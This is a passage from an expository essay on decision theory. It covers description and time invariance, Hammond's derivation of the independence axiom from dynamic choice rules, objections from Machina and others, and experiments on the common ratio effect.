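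Agreement on one pair of wordings proves little, since the next pair may differ. If we can see how the procedure works, we can look instead for a feature that guarantees invariance. Tversky and Kahneman describe two. The first is a canonical representation, a standard form into which the procedure converts every problem before evaluating anything. They illustrate the need for it with two decisions that the agent faces together:

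- Decision 1: A, a sure gain of $240, or B, a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- Decision 2: C, a sure loss of $750, or D, a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Someone who avoids risk with gains but takes risks to avoid losses chooses A and D, as most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents did. Together these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. A procedure that prefers more money to less will never choose A and D if it combines the decisions before evaluating them, but it may if it evaluates them separately, even when it maximises expected utility within each decision.

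The second guarantee is to value every gamble at its average payoff in money, because then the agent gets the same result whether it combines the gambles before or after evaluating them. A is then worth $240, B is worth $250, and C and D are each worth −$750. The agent therefore chooses B over A, so it cannot end up with A and D. But this remedy is drastic because it rules out any aversion to risk.

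### Equivalences that take work to see

Converting a problem to standard form can take more work than the problem is worth. In *Order dependence in preference elicitation*, a blog post about the theorem, MacIver imagines an agent choosing between $100 and a prize of $200 that is paid only if a set of 1,000 logical formulae is satisfiable. The set is satisfiable if some way of labelling the variables true or false makes every formula true. Finding such a labelling could take an enormous amount of computation, so the agent takes the $100.

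Now suppose the agent is first offered a different choice, between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if one particular labelling satisfies the formulae. Checking a single labelling is only just worth the effort. The agent checks, finds that the labelling works, and takes the $200. When the original offer comes next, the agent takes the $200 again because it has just seen a solution.

The formulae are satisfiable all along, so by a strict reading of extensionality, "$200 if they are satisfiable" is just a way of describing $200. Tversky and Kahneman's version is hardly more lenient, because they require the same choice without reflection if enough reflection would reveal the equivalence. But that much reflection may be more than any real agent can manage. MacIver observes that people generally apply the theorem's axioms to "logically omniscient" agents, who have already thought through everything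 their beliefs imply. An ordinary agent could make its answers consistent by always choosing the $100, but it would then miss an easy profit.

Whether this is a failure of the consistency hypothesis depends on how we record the menu. The agent's taste for money never changes. Before the computation, the conditional prize was, as far as the agent could tell, an uncertain $200 that required a lot of thinking. Afterwards it was $200 for sure. A single ranking explains both answers if we record the options as they appeared to the agent, but if we record them by their logical content, the agent reversed its choice. The description check should therefore include a record, in the history h, of what the procedure has already computed. A reversal after a useful computation is much weaker evidence against a stable ranking than a reversal after a change of wording alone.

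Agents may also need to work out their own tastes. *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (Ergin and Sarver, 2005) describes a diner whose restaurant is decided by a coin toss. Heads means a seafood restaurant, which serves tuna and salmon, and tails means a steak restaurant, which serves filet mignon and ribeye. The diner either chooses a dish for each restaurant before the toss or orders after it. If the diner would choose salmon and filet mignon either way, both procedures give an even chance of each dish. But the diner may prefer to order after the toss, because then they only have to decide between the dishes at one restaurant.

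For example, suppose that working out which of two dishes is better takes 1 unit of effort and improves the meal by 1.5 units on average. The effort is worthwhile after the toss. Before the toss, thinking about the fish takes the same effort but has only a 50% chance of being useful, so the average gain is 0.75 and the diner doesn't bother. A diner who has to plan therefore names a dish without much thought and might order differently at the table. Ergin and Sarver argue that an independence axiom for menus of lotteries, which would rule out this aversion to planning, requires thinking to take no effort. So a plan can differ from a later choice because thinking takes effort, even when the underlying ranking hasn't changed.

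### Changing the date of choice

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse. He gives the agent a separate ranking of dated payments for each date on which it might choose.

- Stationarity: on any one date of choice, putting off both payments by the same length of time leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Time invariance: the ranking is the same on every date of choice if we measure delays from that date, as if restarting a stopwatch.
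- Time consistency: the ranking is the same on every date of choice if we keep the payments' calendar dates fixed.

Halevy's experimental design tests all three with three questions. What is the smallest payment in one week that the agent would accept instead of $100 today? What is the smallest payment in five weeks that it would accept instead of $100 in four weeks? And once four weeks have passed, what is the smallest payment one week later that it would accept instead of $100 immediately? Here are three imaginary agents.

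| Agent | Today: now or in 1 week | Today: in 4 weeks or in 5 | After 4 weeks: now or in 1 week | Property satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always impatient about the present | $108 | $102 | $108 | Time invariance |
| Has rent due today | $108 | $102 | $102 | Time consistency |
| Becomes less patient with age | $102 | $102 | $108 | Stationarity |

Stationarity requires the first and second answers to match, time invariance requires the first and third to match, and time consistency requires the second and third to match. An agent with any two of these properties therefore has the third.

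Halevy proves this for all dates and amounts. Suppose that on day 0 the agent finds $100 on day 28 exactly as good as $102 on day 35. By time invariance, on day 28 it finds $100 on day 56 exactly as good as $102 on day 63. By stationarity, the two payments remain equally good if we move both 28 days closer. So on day 28 the agent still finds $100 on day 28 exactly as good as $102 on day 35, as time consistency requires. The other two cases use similar steps.

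An agent that keeps the same ranking on every date of choice is time consistent if we label outcomes by calendar date, and time invariant if we label them by delay. Neither labelling requires stationarity, which restricts the ranking on a single day. A utility function can assign any numbers to dated payments, so the agent that is always impatient about the present can satisfy all four axioms on any given day.

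Halevy remarks that most of the literature has implicitly assumed time invariance, which is a stronger assumption than it sounds. *Time consistency and stationarity* discusses a wine drinker whose preferences violate stationarity but who never disagrees with their future self about whether to have wine on day 10. It finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity. By Halevy's result, anyone who keeps time consistency without stationarity must drop time invariance. The tenant in the table is an example. It is sensible to need money on the day the rent is due, and this need gives a single ranking of payments by calendar date.

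A procedure that fails only one of time invariance and time consistency still has a single ranking under the other labelling of dates. It lacks a single ranking under both labellings only if it fails both properties. A stationary agent that fails one also fails the other, because stationarity and either property together imply the third.

### Changing the date of the news

A procedure's choices may also depend on when the result of a gamble becomes known. In an example from *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory* (Pope and Selten, 2010), someone decides at time 0 whether to take up a business opportunity that will bring a gain or a loss at time 10. The dates of choice and payment are fixed, but the person might learn the result at any time from 1 to 9. Pope and Selten call this moment the resolution time. They point out that standard expected utility theory leaves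 it out, although many people want their exam results as soon as possible and many would rather not know years ahead on which day they will die. Someone who buys a lottery ticket might prefer a late draw because it leaves more time to hope.

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, give axioms for agents that distinguish lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. No single utility function over payoffs can represent such an agent's choices. A simple case of their formula shows why. In this case, the value of a situation depends on what the agent consumes now and on the expected value of what follows. We hold present consumption fixed and let the agent square the expected value of what follows. The later value is 1 for the best prize, 0.6 for a middling prize, and 0 for no prize.

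The agent chooses between the middling prize for sure and a fair coin toss that gives either the best prize or nothing. The sure prize is worth 0.6² = 0.36. If the toss happens at once, the agent knows the result before it squares, so the gamble is worth the average of 1² and 0², which is 0.5. If the toss happens later, the agent squares the average of 1 and 0, which gives 0.25. It therefore takes the gamble when the toss is early and refuses it when the toss is late. To represent both choices, a single utility function would have to put the middling prize both below and above the halfway point between nothing and the best prize.

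Pope and Selten reject this approach. As they read it, the theory gives each outcome x a utility z(x, τ) that depends on the resolution time τ, and then takes the expected value. They add the requirement that the resolution time should matter less and less as one outcome becomes almost certain. As the probability of x approaches one, the expected value approaches z(x, τ), and by their requirement it must also approach the utility of having x for sure. Then z(x, τ) is the same for every τ, and the resolution time cannot matter at all. They would therefore drop the expected-value form.

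The argument works against that form, but the squaring agent doesn't have it. If this agent has a chance p of the best prize and otherwise gets nothing, an early toss is worth p to it and a late toss is worth p². The difference, p(1 − p), shrinks to zero as p approaches one, which is what Pope and Selten require. Their objection therefore seems not to apply to the recursive version of the theory, which *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) attributes to Kreps and Porteus.

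People often prefer early news because they can use it to plan. The person with the business opportunity could borrow against a gain or start saving after a loss, so early news changes what they consume. Kubler and colleagues distinguish this planning value of early news about income from a purely psychological preference for early news about consumption itself. To test a procedure for the psychological preference, we have to make sure it cannot use the news.

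Kubler and colleagues explain that, in the standard models, an agent who is time consistent and indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved generally cannot have attitudes to risk that vary independently of its attitudes to time. They derive conditions under which all three properties can hold in a problem of saving and investment, but these conditions restrict the returns on the investments as well as the agent's preferences.

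### How a failed check lets a procedure escape

Suppose a procedure values money by its square root on Mondays and by the plain amount on Tuesdays. It must choose between £40 for sure and a gamble with equal chances of £100 and nothing.

| | £40 for sure | Even chance of £100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | √40 ≈ 6.3 | ½ × √100 = 5 | The sure £40 |
| Tuesday | 40 | ½ × 100 = 50 | The gamble |

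The procedure maximises expected utility each day, so each day's choices satisfy all four axioms. But no single function u fits both days, because Monday's choice requires u(40) to be greater than ½u(100) + ½u(0) and Tuesday's requires it to be smaller. Relabelling the payments by delay or by calendar date doesn't remove the reversal, which occurs both when the money always arrives immediately and when it always arrives on Friday. Under this procedure, the gamble is worth £25 on Monday and £50 on Tuesday, so any sure amount in between produces the same reversal as £40.

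The Monday and Tuesday procedure satisfies independence on each day. But a procedure that violates independence can go undetected if we check its choices one at a time. The axiom connects the ranking of L and M with the ranking of two mixtures, so a single strict choice between two different lotteries can never violate it. Suppose the agent chooses L over M. The lotteries differ and the probabilities in each sum to one, so some outcome must be more likely under L than under M. Give that outcome utility 1 and every other outcome utility 0. L then has the higher expected utility, so some expected-utility maximiser would make the same choice.

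The utility function may be strange. If someone takes £40 when they could have £50, a function that peaks at £40 will fit. A single choice can be more informative when we already know something about the agent's utility, though that knowledge comes from outside the four axioms. For instance, choosing the combination of A and D over B and C is incompatible with any utility function that always increases with money.

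The earlier agent that counts disappointment double takes a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. Mixing each option in the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing gives the second pair, so the two choices together violate independence. If the agent makes the first choice on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and nothing requires the two days to agree, a different utility function can explain each choice. Square-root utility fits Monday's choice, since √3,000 ≈ 54.8 and 0.8 × √4,000 ≈ 50.6. Linear utility fits Tuesday's, since 20% of 4,000 is 800 and 25% of 3,000 is 750. With only one choice from each day, an observer can't tell this agent from one that obeys every axiom each day and changes its utility function overnight.

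A single choice between two options can't violate the other axioms either. Completeness can't fail if the agent has to choose. Violating transitivity takes at least three pairwise choices that form a cycle. Continuity on its own never conflicts with a finite record of strict choices, because some continuous ranking fits any such record without a cycle.

The axioms therefore constrain only choices that we may pool, and we can test a pooled record of strict choices between pairs exactly. One utility function fits the whole record unless some lottery over the chosen options gives the same final probabilities as a lottery that replaces each chosen option with the one rejected for it. If such a lottery exists, no utility function fits, because the chosen options would need a higher average expected utility than the rejected ones, but identical final probabilities make the two averages equal.

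The disappointed agent fails this test. If its Monday pair has a weight of one fifth and its Tuesday pair four fifths, the chosen options average out to a 20% chance of 3,000 and a 16% chance of 4,000, and so do the rejected ones. If a procedure passes the test within each description and date but fails it on the pooled record, the failure is in the consistency hypothesis. But that conclusion requires several choices under each condition, because a record of one pairwise choice always passes.

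When a menu has three or more options, a single choice can contradict expected utility, because the chooser compares the chosen option with each of the others. Suppose a couple can afford one holiday. One partner wants Cardiff and the other wants Amsterdam, and they think tossing a coin is fairer than simply picking either city. If they can choose Cardiff, Amsterdam or the toss, strictly preferring the toss contradicts expected utility. The toss has an expected utility halfway between those of the two cities, so it can't have a higher expected utility than both.

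Completeness requires the couple to rank one city at least as high as the other, say Cardiff. Mixing Cardiff half and half with itself gives Cardiff for sure, while mixing Amsterdam half and half with Cardiff gives the coin toss. Independence then requires Cardiff to rank at least as high as the toss, which contradicts the couple's strict preference for the toss. The same argument works if Amsterdam ranks higher. The preference must be strict because a couple that was indifferent between the cities might toss a coin just to settle the matter. It is strict if they would pay a little for the toss when they could pick a city for free.

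More generally, a strict choice from a finite menu fits some utility function unless the chosen lottery is a mixture of the others. The only mixture of a single lottery is that lottery itself, so a strict choice between two different lotteries always fits some utility function.

The couple could pass every check on description and timing. They might rank every plan by multiplying one partner's chance of Cardiff by the other's chance of Amsterdam, which gives 0 for either city and ¼ for a fair coin toss between them, whatever the wording or the day. This single, stable ranking violates independence, unless a city won by a fair toss counts as a different outcome from the same city simply picked. A single choice can show the violation only if all three options are available together. If the couple chooses the toss over Cardiff on Monday and the toss over Amsterdam on Tuesday, each choice fits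 some utility function, and the choices are contradictory only if the same function has to fit both days.

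## Deriving the independence axiom from rules for choice over time

One way to connect an agent's separate choices is to put them into a single problem that unfolds in stages and ask how a sensible agent would act at each stage. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, the economist Hammond (1988) showed that a few plausible rules for acting in stages imply the independence axiom. Even *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay that rejects the axiom, treats his result as the best argument for it.

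A decision tree is a diagram of a problem that unfolds in stages, branching from a single starting point. At a choice point the agent picks the branch, and at a chance point a random event with known probabilities determines it. Each path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice point it might reach. Given a plan, only chance determines the outcome, so each plan leads to a lottery, whose probabilities we find by multiplying along the paths.

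Suppose a gate opens with probability 25%. If it stays shut, the agent gets nothing. If it opens, the agent chooses between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. A plan to take the 3,000 gives a 25% chance of 3,000, and a plan to gamble gives a 20% chance of 4,000.

A person with the same preferences as the agent that counts disappointment double plans at the start to gamble, because they prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Then the gate opens, and they must choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. They normally prefer the sure 3,000 in this choice. If they take it, they abandon their plan, even though the plan already allowed for the gate opening.

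### Three rules that imply the axiom

In the general version of this tree, the gate opens with probability p. If it opens, the agent chooses between lotteries L and M; otherwise, the agent gets lottery N. The symbol ≽ denotes the agent's ranking of lotteries offered with no gate beforehand, and we assume this ranking is the same on every date. "Plan L" means taking L if the gate opens, and "plan M" means taking M.

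- Reduction: at the start, the agent ranks plan L at least as high as plan M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.
- Dynamic consistency: once the gate has opened, the agent ranks L at least as high as M exactly when it ranked plan L at least as high as plan M at the start.
- Separability: once the gate has opened, the agent ranks L at least as high as M exactly when L ≽ M.

Under separability, once the gate is open, the agent chooses between L and M as if it had faced only that choice from the start, regardless of the gate's odds and the lottery N. Most economists call this rule consequentialism.

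The proof takes one step per rule:

1. Suppose L ≽ M. By separability, the agent ranks L at least as high as M once the gate has opened.
2. By dynamic consistency, it ranked plan L at least as high as plan M at the start.
3. By reduction, pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

Each rule is an "if and only if" statement, so the steps also work in reverse, which gives both directions of the independence axiom. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains the intuition with a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets the same thing whatever it planned. If it lands heads, the agent faces the original choice again and should presumably choose as before.

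The gate must have some chance of opening. If p were zero, both plans would lead to N, so reduction would make them equally good. Dynamic consistency would then make L and M equally good at the choice point, and separability would make them equally good on their own, so the agent would be indifferent among all lotteries. To avoid this, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) allows only positive probabilities at chance points.

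The proof depends on chance coming before the choice, but not on how much time separates them, so the gate could open a second before the choice. Hence the word "atemporal" in Karni and Schmeidler's *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory* (1991). Volij (1994) put all three rules in a title, *Dynamic Consistency, Consequentialism and The Reduction of Compound Lotteries*. Popular accounts often leave one out. *On The Independence Axiom*, for example, derives independence from dynamic consistency and consequentialism and never mentions reduction. Without reduction, the proof stops at step 2, with a ranking of plans.

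### Giving up one of the rules

Let L be 3,000 for sure, M an 80% chance of 4,000, and N nothing. The person behind the 25% gate prefers L to M, so the three rules require them to prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000. They prefer the opposite, so they break at least one rule. Here is what happens if they break only one.

| Rule given up | Plan at the start | Choice once the gate opens |
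|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Take 3,000 | Take 3,000 |
| Dynamic consistency | Gamble | Take 3,000 |
| Separability | Gamble | Gamble |

A person who gives up reduction never changes their mind. They don't treat a 25% chance of getting to choose, and then choosing 3,000, as equivalent to a 25% chance of 3,000. The disappointed agent behaves this way when it evaluates a gamble one stage at a time.

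A person who gives up dynamic consistency treats the two layouts alike at the start but drops the plan when the gate opens. A person who gives up separability carries out the plan, and so takes a gamble they would refuse if it were offered without a gate.

Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, sorts the replies to Hammond by the assumption each one drops. Grant, Kajii and Polak drop reduction. Karni and Safra drop dynamic consistency and have the agent forecast its own later choices, which economists call sophisticated choice. The most common reply, from the economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen, drops separability and has the agent stick to its plan, which McClennen calls resolute choice.

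### What Hammond assumed and proved

Hammond's own premises are arranged differently, and his names for them are confusing. In Hammond (1991), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, he starts with a rule of behaviour that names one or more acceptable options at every choice point of a tree. He then imposes three axioms:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every logically possible finite tree.
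- Consistency: if we cut off the part of a tree that starts at some point and treat it as a new tree, the rule names the same options there as it did in the full tree.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same final lotteries available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same final lotteries in both.

So Hammond's "consistency" is separability, and his "consequentialism" takes the place of both reduction and dynamic consistency. For example, the tree with the 25% gate offers the same two lotteries as a tree with a single choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Consequentialism requires the agent to end up with the same lottery in both trees. People who drop reduction and people who drop dynamic consistency both violate consequentialism, because they take the 3,000 behind the gate but choose the 20% chance of 4,000 in the tree with a single choice. People who drop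 separability satisfy consequentialism but violate Hammond's consistency.

Hammond derives from these axioms a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence, and shows that maximising any such ranking gives behaviour that satisfies the axioms. His axioms are therefore equivalent to all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except continuity. For example, an agent might always prefer the lottery with the higher chance of Cardiff, however small the difference, and consider the chance of Bangkok only to break ties. This agent satisfies Hammond's three axioms but has no utility function. Hammond excludes it with a fourth axiom, under which an option that stays acceptable as the probabilities approach a limit is also acceptable at the limit.

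In *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, Gul and Lantto (1990) consider two-stage trees and assume that the agent already has a complete and transitive ranking of final lotteries, which it uses to choose its plan. Adding separability then gives independence, a result they credit to Hammond. Hammond's own version goes further because he derives the ranking instead of assuming it.

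Completeness looks too easy to derive, since Hammond's rule must name at least one option at every choice point. Grilo's (2026) forum post about the theorem, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, includes the objection that an agent might accept either of two options because it can't compare them, and they would then count as equally good under the theorem. The objection is correct for a single pair, but Hammond's axioms exclude the usual behaviour of an agent that can't compare some options.

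Suppose an agent can't compare Cardiff with Bangkok, so it accepts either. Adding £10 to Cardiff doesn't settle the matter, so it also accepts either Bangkok or Cardiff with £10. It would never take plain Cardiff over Cardiff with £10. We can offer these three holidays in trees with two choices:

- The last choice is between plain Cardiff and Cardiff with £10. The agent never ends up with plain Cardiff.
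- The last choice is between plain Cardiff and Bangkok. The agent would accept either there, so it can rule out plain Cardiff only by taking Cardiff with £10 at the start.
- The last choice is between Bangkok and Cardiff with £10. The agent would accept either there.

Consequentialism requires the acceptable results to be the same in all three trees. In the first two, the only acceptable result is Cardiff with £10. But in the third, an agent that goes on to the last choice may end up with Bangkok, and one that doesn't gets Cardiff without the £10. So no behaviour with these gaps satisfies the axioms.

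### Risks already borne

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa's 1968 version of the argument, which Lotito describes, makes it easier to see what separability excludes. A gate opens with probability 11%, and behind it the agent chooses between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If the gate stays closed, the agent gets $1 million in one decision tree and nothing in the other.

In the tree with the $1 million fallback, the safe plan guarantees $1 million, while the risky plan gives an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the tree with no fallback, the safe plan gives an 11% chance of $1 million and the risky plan gives a 10% chance of $5 million. People typically prefer the safe plan with the fallback and the risky plan without it, a pattern known as the Allais paradox. Once the gate has opened, what remains of the two trees is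 identical, so an agent that satisfies separability must make the same choice in both. If it has the typical preferences, it must therefore abandon one of its plans.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objects that no one with non-expected utility preferences should accept separability. As Gul and Lantto quote him, consequentialism is essentially "a dynamic version of the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject". An agent violates independence because the value it puts on one branch depends on what the other branches hold, so it would be odd for this agent to stop caring about those branches as soon as chance rules them out. In Machina's view, a risk the agent has run without suffering the bad result is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it is still relevant.

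Once the gate has opened, an agent of this kind can rank L and M by comparing the whole lotteries pL + (1 − p)N and pM + (1 − p)N, even though N can no longer happen. It then satisfies reduction and dynamic consistency whatever ranking of lotteries it started with. So, as Gul and Lantto point out, these two rules put no restriction on the ranking without separability.

If the disappointed agent follows this recipe, its choice depends on how likely the gate was to open. When the gate has probability p of opening, the agent values the plan to take 3,000 at 3,000p/(2 − p) and the plan to gamble at 3,200p/(2 − 0.8p). These values are equal when p is 50%. The agent takes the 3,000 if p was higher than that and gambles if it was lower. It therefore has to remember p after it has passed through the gate.

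The agent also becomes more willing to gamble as p falls. When p is tiny, the two plans are worth nearly 1,500p and 1,600p, in the same ratio as their average payoffs. After enough unlikely gates, the agent would act almost like one that maximises average winnings. Segal (1997), in *Dynamic consistency and reference points*, shows that an agent can keep reduction and dynamic consistency without drifting towards expected utility in this way.

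Machina also has an example about fairness, which Wakker retells. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. Like the couple choosing between two cities, she would rather toss a coin than pick. She announces that heads means Abigail and tails means Benjamin, and the coin lands heads. Benjamin points out that she preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. Under separability his argument holds, because her options are the same as before the toss. The same argument would apply after every later toss, so nobody would ever get the treat. The obvious answer is that Benjamin has already had his chance, which is a fact about the past. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls the mother's preferences clearly rational, on the grounds that a rational agent can value fairness.

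### Hammond's reply

Hammond describes his consistency axiom as "almost tautological". When the agent reaches a choice point, it faces only the part of the tree ahead of it, so only the recommendation for that part applies. If the agent remembers an earlier resolution and cares about keeping it, whether it does so should be part of the outcome. He would say the same about fairness. If it matters to the mother that Abigail won the treat in a fair toss, then "Abigail gets the treat after winning a toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her", and the mother's options have changed after all. Hammond accepts that consequentialism can be made true by definition if we add enough to the outcomes. He would rather argue about what belongs in an outcome than about the axiom.

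He also doesn't see broken plans as a problem. In the 2022 paper he writes that planned behaviour is typically inconsistent, but this is irrelevant because actual behaviour is consistent by construction. At each choice point, the agent does what it judges best there. Lotito notes that no agent can be inconsistent in this sense, since any sequence of moves carries out some plan.

This reply makes one of Hammond's axioms true by definition, but the other then needs defending. If we define the agent's behaviour at a choice point as whatever it would do if the rest of the tree stood alone, the person behind the 25% gate takes the 3,000 and satisfies Hammond's consistency. But they would still choose the 20% chance of 4,000 in the tree with a single choice, so they now violate his consequentialism. Machina's agent knows that the gate has opened and that only what lies ahead can still happen, but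 it doesn't follow that it should care about nothing else.

Machina's charge is also a little too strong. Separability differs from independence, because someone can satisfy it and still violate independence by dropping their plan. It also has some appeal of its own. Hammond borrows an example from Savage, who first made the typical Allais choices himself and later decided that they were a mistake. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the extra seems trifling next to the price of the car. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio. The cost of the car is the same either way, so it shouldn't affect the decision. Many people would say the same about a gate that has already opened, at least when only money is at stake, but they are much less likely to say it about Benjamin's lost toss.

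### A weaker form of separability

Gul and Lantto look for a position between Hammond and Machina. They allow an agent to be disappointed or elated by how chance has turned out, but only if its options have changed. Suppose a lottery was among the best available at the start and is still available now, and everything available now was also available at the start. Then choosing that lottery must still be acceptable. This rule doesn't constrain the person behind the 25% gate, because a sure 3,000 wasn't available at the start.

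The weaker rule is equivalent to betweenness for agents that choose plans by their final lotteries, prefer better chances of more money and satisfy a continuity condition. Betweenness means that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. The disappointed agent satisfies betweenness, so it can break independence and full separability while keeping the weaker rule.

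Gul and Lantto prove that two other conditions are equivalent to betweenness for these agents. One is that the agent can plan each branch separately. Suppose a commuter considers two plans tied for best. One is to drive if it rains and cycle if it's sunny, and the other is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it's sunny. Then the plan to drive if it rains and walk if it's sunny must be just as good.

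Wakker gives an example of how this can fail. A coin is about to land, and whichever way it falls, the person will choose between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100. According to a formula that psychologists fitted to people's choices, the best plan is to take the $40 after either result, the next best is to gamble after either result, and the worst is to do one of each. So whether the person should take the $40 after heads depends on what they would have done after tails. The plan with one of each is an even mixture of the $40 and the gamble, and it violates betweenness because it ranks below both.

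The other condition is that, in each tree, the agent chooses like an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function may depend on the tree. For the disappointed agent, this function adds 1 for each unit above the value of the best lottery available in that tree and subtracts 2 for each unit below it. When the choice between 3,000 and the gamble stands alone, that value is 3,000, so the sure amount has an expected utility of 0 and the gamble has −400. With the 25% gate in front, the value is about 444. Planning to gamble then has an expected utility of 0, and planning to take the 3,000 has about −28.

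### Stable preferences without independence

The simplest failures of dynamic consistency involve no risk. Lotito describes Hammond's 1976 example of someone deciding whether to try an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and stop before it does harm, and would rather abstain than become an addict. But once they have started, their ranking changes and they prefer to carry on. A stable ranking would be enough to prevent this inconsistency.

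If the gate is certain to open (p = 1), the three rules together only require the agent to rank L and M the same way at the start and at the choice point, which stability over time guarantees. If p is below 1, the rules also restrict how the agent treats the lottery it might have got instead.

The disappointed agent shows why stability isn't enough to derive independence. Suppose it values every menu of lotteries by the same formula, whatever the wording, date or history, and gives up its plan when the gate opens. In the notation C(X; d, t, h), its choices depend only on X. It therefore satisfies the consistency hypothesis, and it satisfies separability because the history h makes no difference, but it violates independence. To derive independence, we would also have to assume that it carries out its plans.

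Now suppose the same agent carries out its plans and gives up separability. It gambles behind the 25% gate and takes the 3,000 when there is no gate. Whether it satisfies the consistency hypothesis depends on what we count as the menu. If the menu includes only what can still happen, the agent faces the same menu in both cases and chooses differently because of its history, so it violates the hypothesis. If the menu consists of the whole lotteries, including the 75% chance of nothing that the agent escaped, the two menus are different and a single ranking explains both choices, so the agent satisfies the hypothesis but still violates independence.

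## Telling the failures apart in experiments with people

The amounts and odds in the disappointed agent's choices come from a real experiment. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine winning 3,000 or 4,000 Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family took home 3,000 a month. Schmidt and Seidl later repeated the problems with small sums of real money in *Reconsidering the common ratio effect* (2014). In experiments of this kind, many people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Economists call this the common ratio effect, because dividing both chances in the first pair by the same number, here four, gives the second pair.

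Kahneman and Tversky also gave people only a 25% chance of reaching the first choice, with nothing otherwise, and asked them to choose before they knew whether they would reach it. The final chances are then the same as in the second pair, but people tended to choose as if they faced the first. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to what they called the isolation effect, in which people often disregard what the options have in common, here the 75% chance of nothing, and compare only the rest.

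The disappointed agent does the same when it values gambles stage by stage. But several other kinds of people could give these answers. One may break the independence axiom, and another may never multiply the probabilities. A third may follow the arithmetic and still be swayed by how the question looks on the page. A fourth may have changed their mind, if the questions come on different days. An experiment has to change one thing at a time to tell these people apart.

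### Five versions of one choice

Four small changes lead from the first pair of options to the second.

| Version | What is new | Rule that requires the same choice as in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of 4,000 | | |
| A gate opens with probability 25%, and then the person makes that choice | A risk comes first | Separability |
| The same gate, but the person commits to a choice before it | The moment of choice | Dynamic consistency |
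| The person picks one of two ready-made two-stage lotteries | A plan becomes a lottery | Description invariance |
| A 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000 | One stage instead of two | Reduction |

Anyone who takes the 3,000 in the top row and the chance of 4,000 in the bottom row must switch somewhere in between. *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) looked for the switch by breaking the effect into steps governed by four principles of dynamic choice and testing them with real money. It found that the principle it calls timing independence failed. This principle requires people who commit before the gate to choose what they would have chosen after it, and corresponds to dynamic consistency in the table.

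The evidence is less clear-cut than that verdict. In *Dynamic Choice, Independence and Emotions*, Hopfensitz and van Winden report that people who committed before the gate took somewhat more risk than people who faced no gate, and people who chose after it took somewhat less. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the difference between the two gated groups was.

Starmer (2000), one of the experimenters, called the result surprising because most theories of dynamic choice assume timing independence. The only exception he knew of was Karni and Safra's model.

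This doesn't show that anybody's ranking changed, since the disappointed agent can abandon its plan while keeping a single ranking throughout. Schmidt and Seidl report two possible explanations from the 1998 paper. People may be tempted into riskier decisions when they commit in advance, or their preferences may shift unexpectedly along the way. Such a shift would count against the consistency hypothesis, but a difference between the two groups' choices doesn't establish that a shift occurred.

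### Why each person gets one question

An obvious design would give everyone all five versions and see whether each person's choices switch between them, but paying participants is difficult. If they keep the winnings from every question, earlier winnings may affect later choices. Many experimenters therefore pay for one question, drawn at random at the end. But this makes the whole session a compound lottery, and each answer is part of a plan for it. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, point out that we can't predict how people will treat this larger problem without assuming some principles of dynamic choice, which are what the experiment is supposed to test. Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt (2011), in *Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk*, note that researchers often defend their payment method by appealing to isolation or to the independence axiom.

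The cautious solution is to ask each person a single paid question and compare groups. This is expensive, and it can't show any one person contradicting themselves. The researcher sees how the share of people choosing an option differs between two groups, which is evidence about individuals only if the groups were alike to begin with.

Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer used this design to test separability. One group chose between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. The other two groups first had to survive a risk by picking from eight grey squares on a screen. One of these groups picked a single square, knowing that six of the eight would lose. The other picked six squares, one after another, knowing that only one of the eight would lose. Both groups had a 25% chance of surviving.

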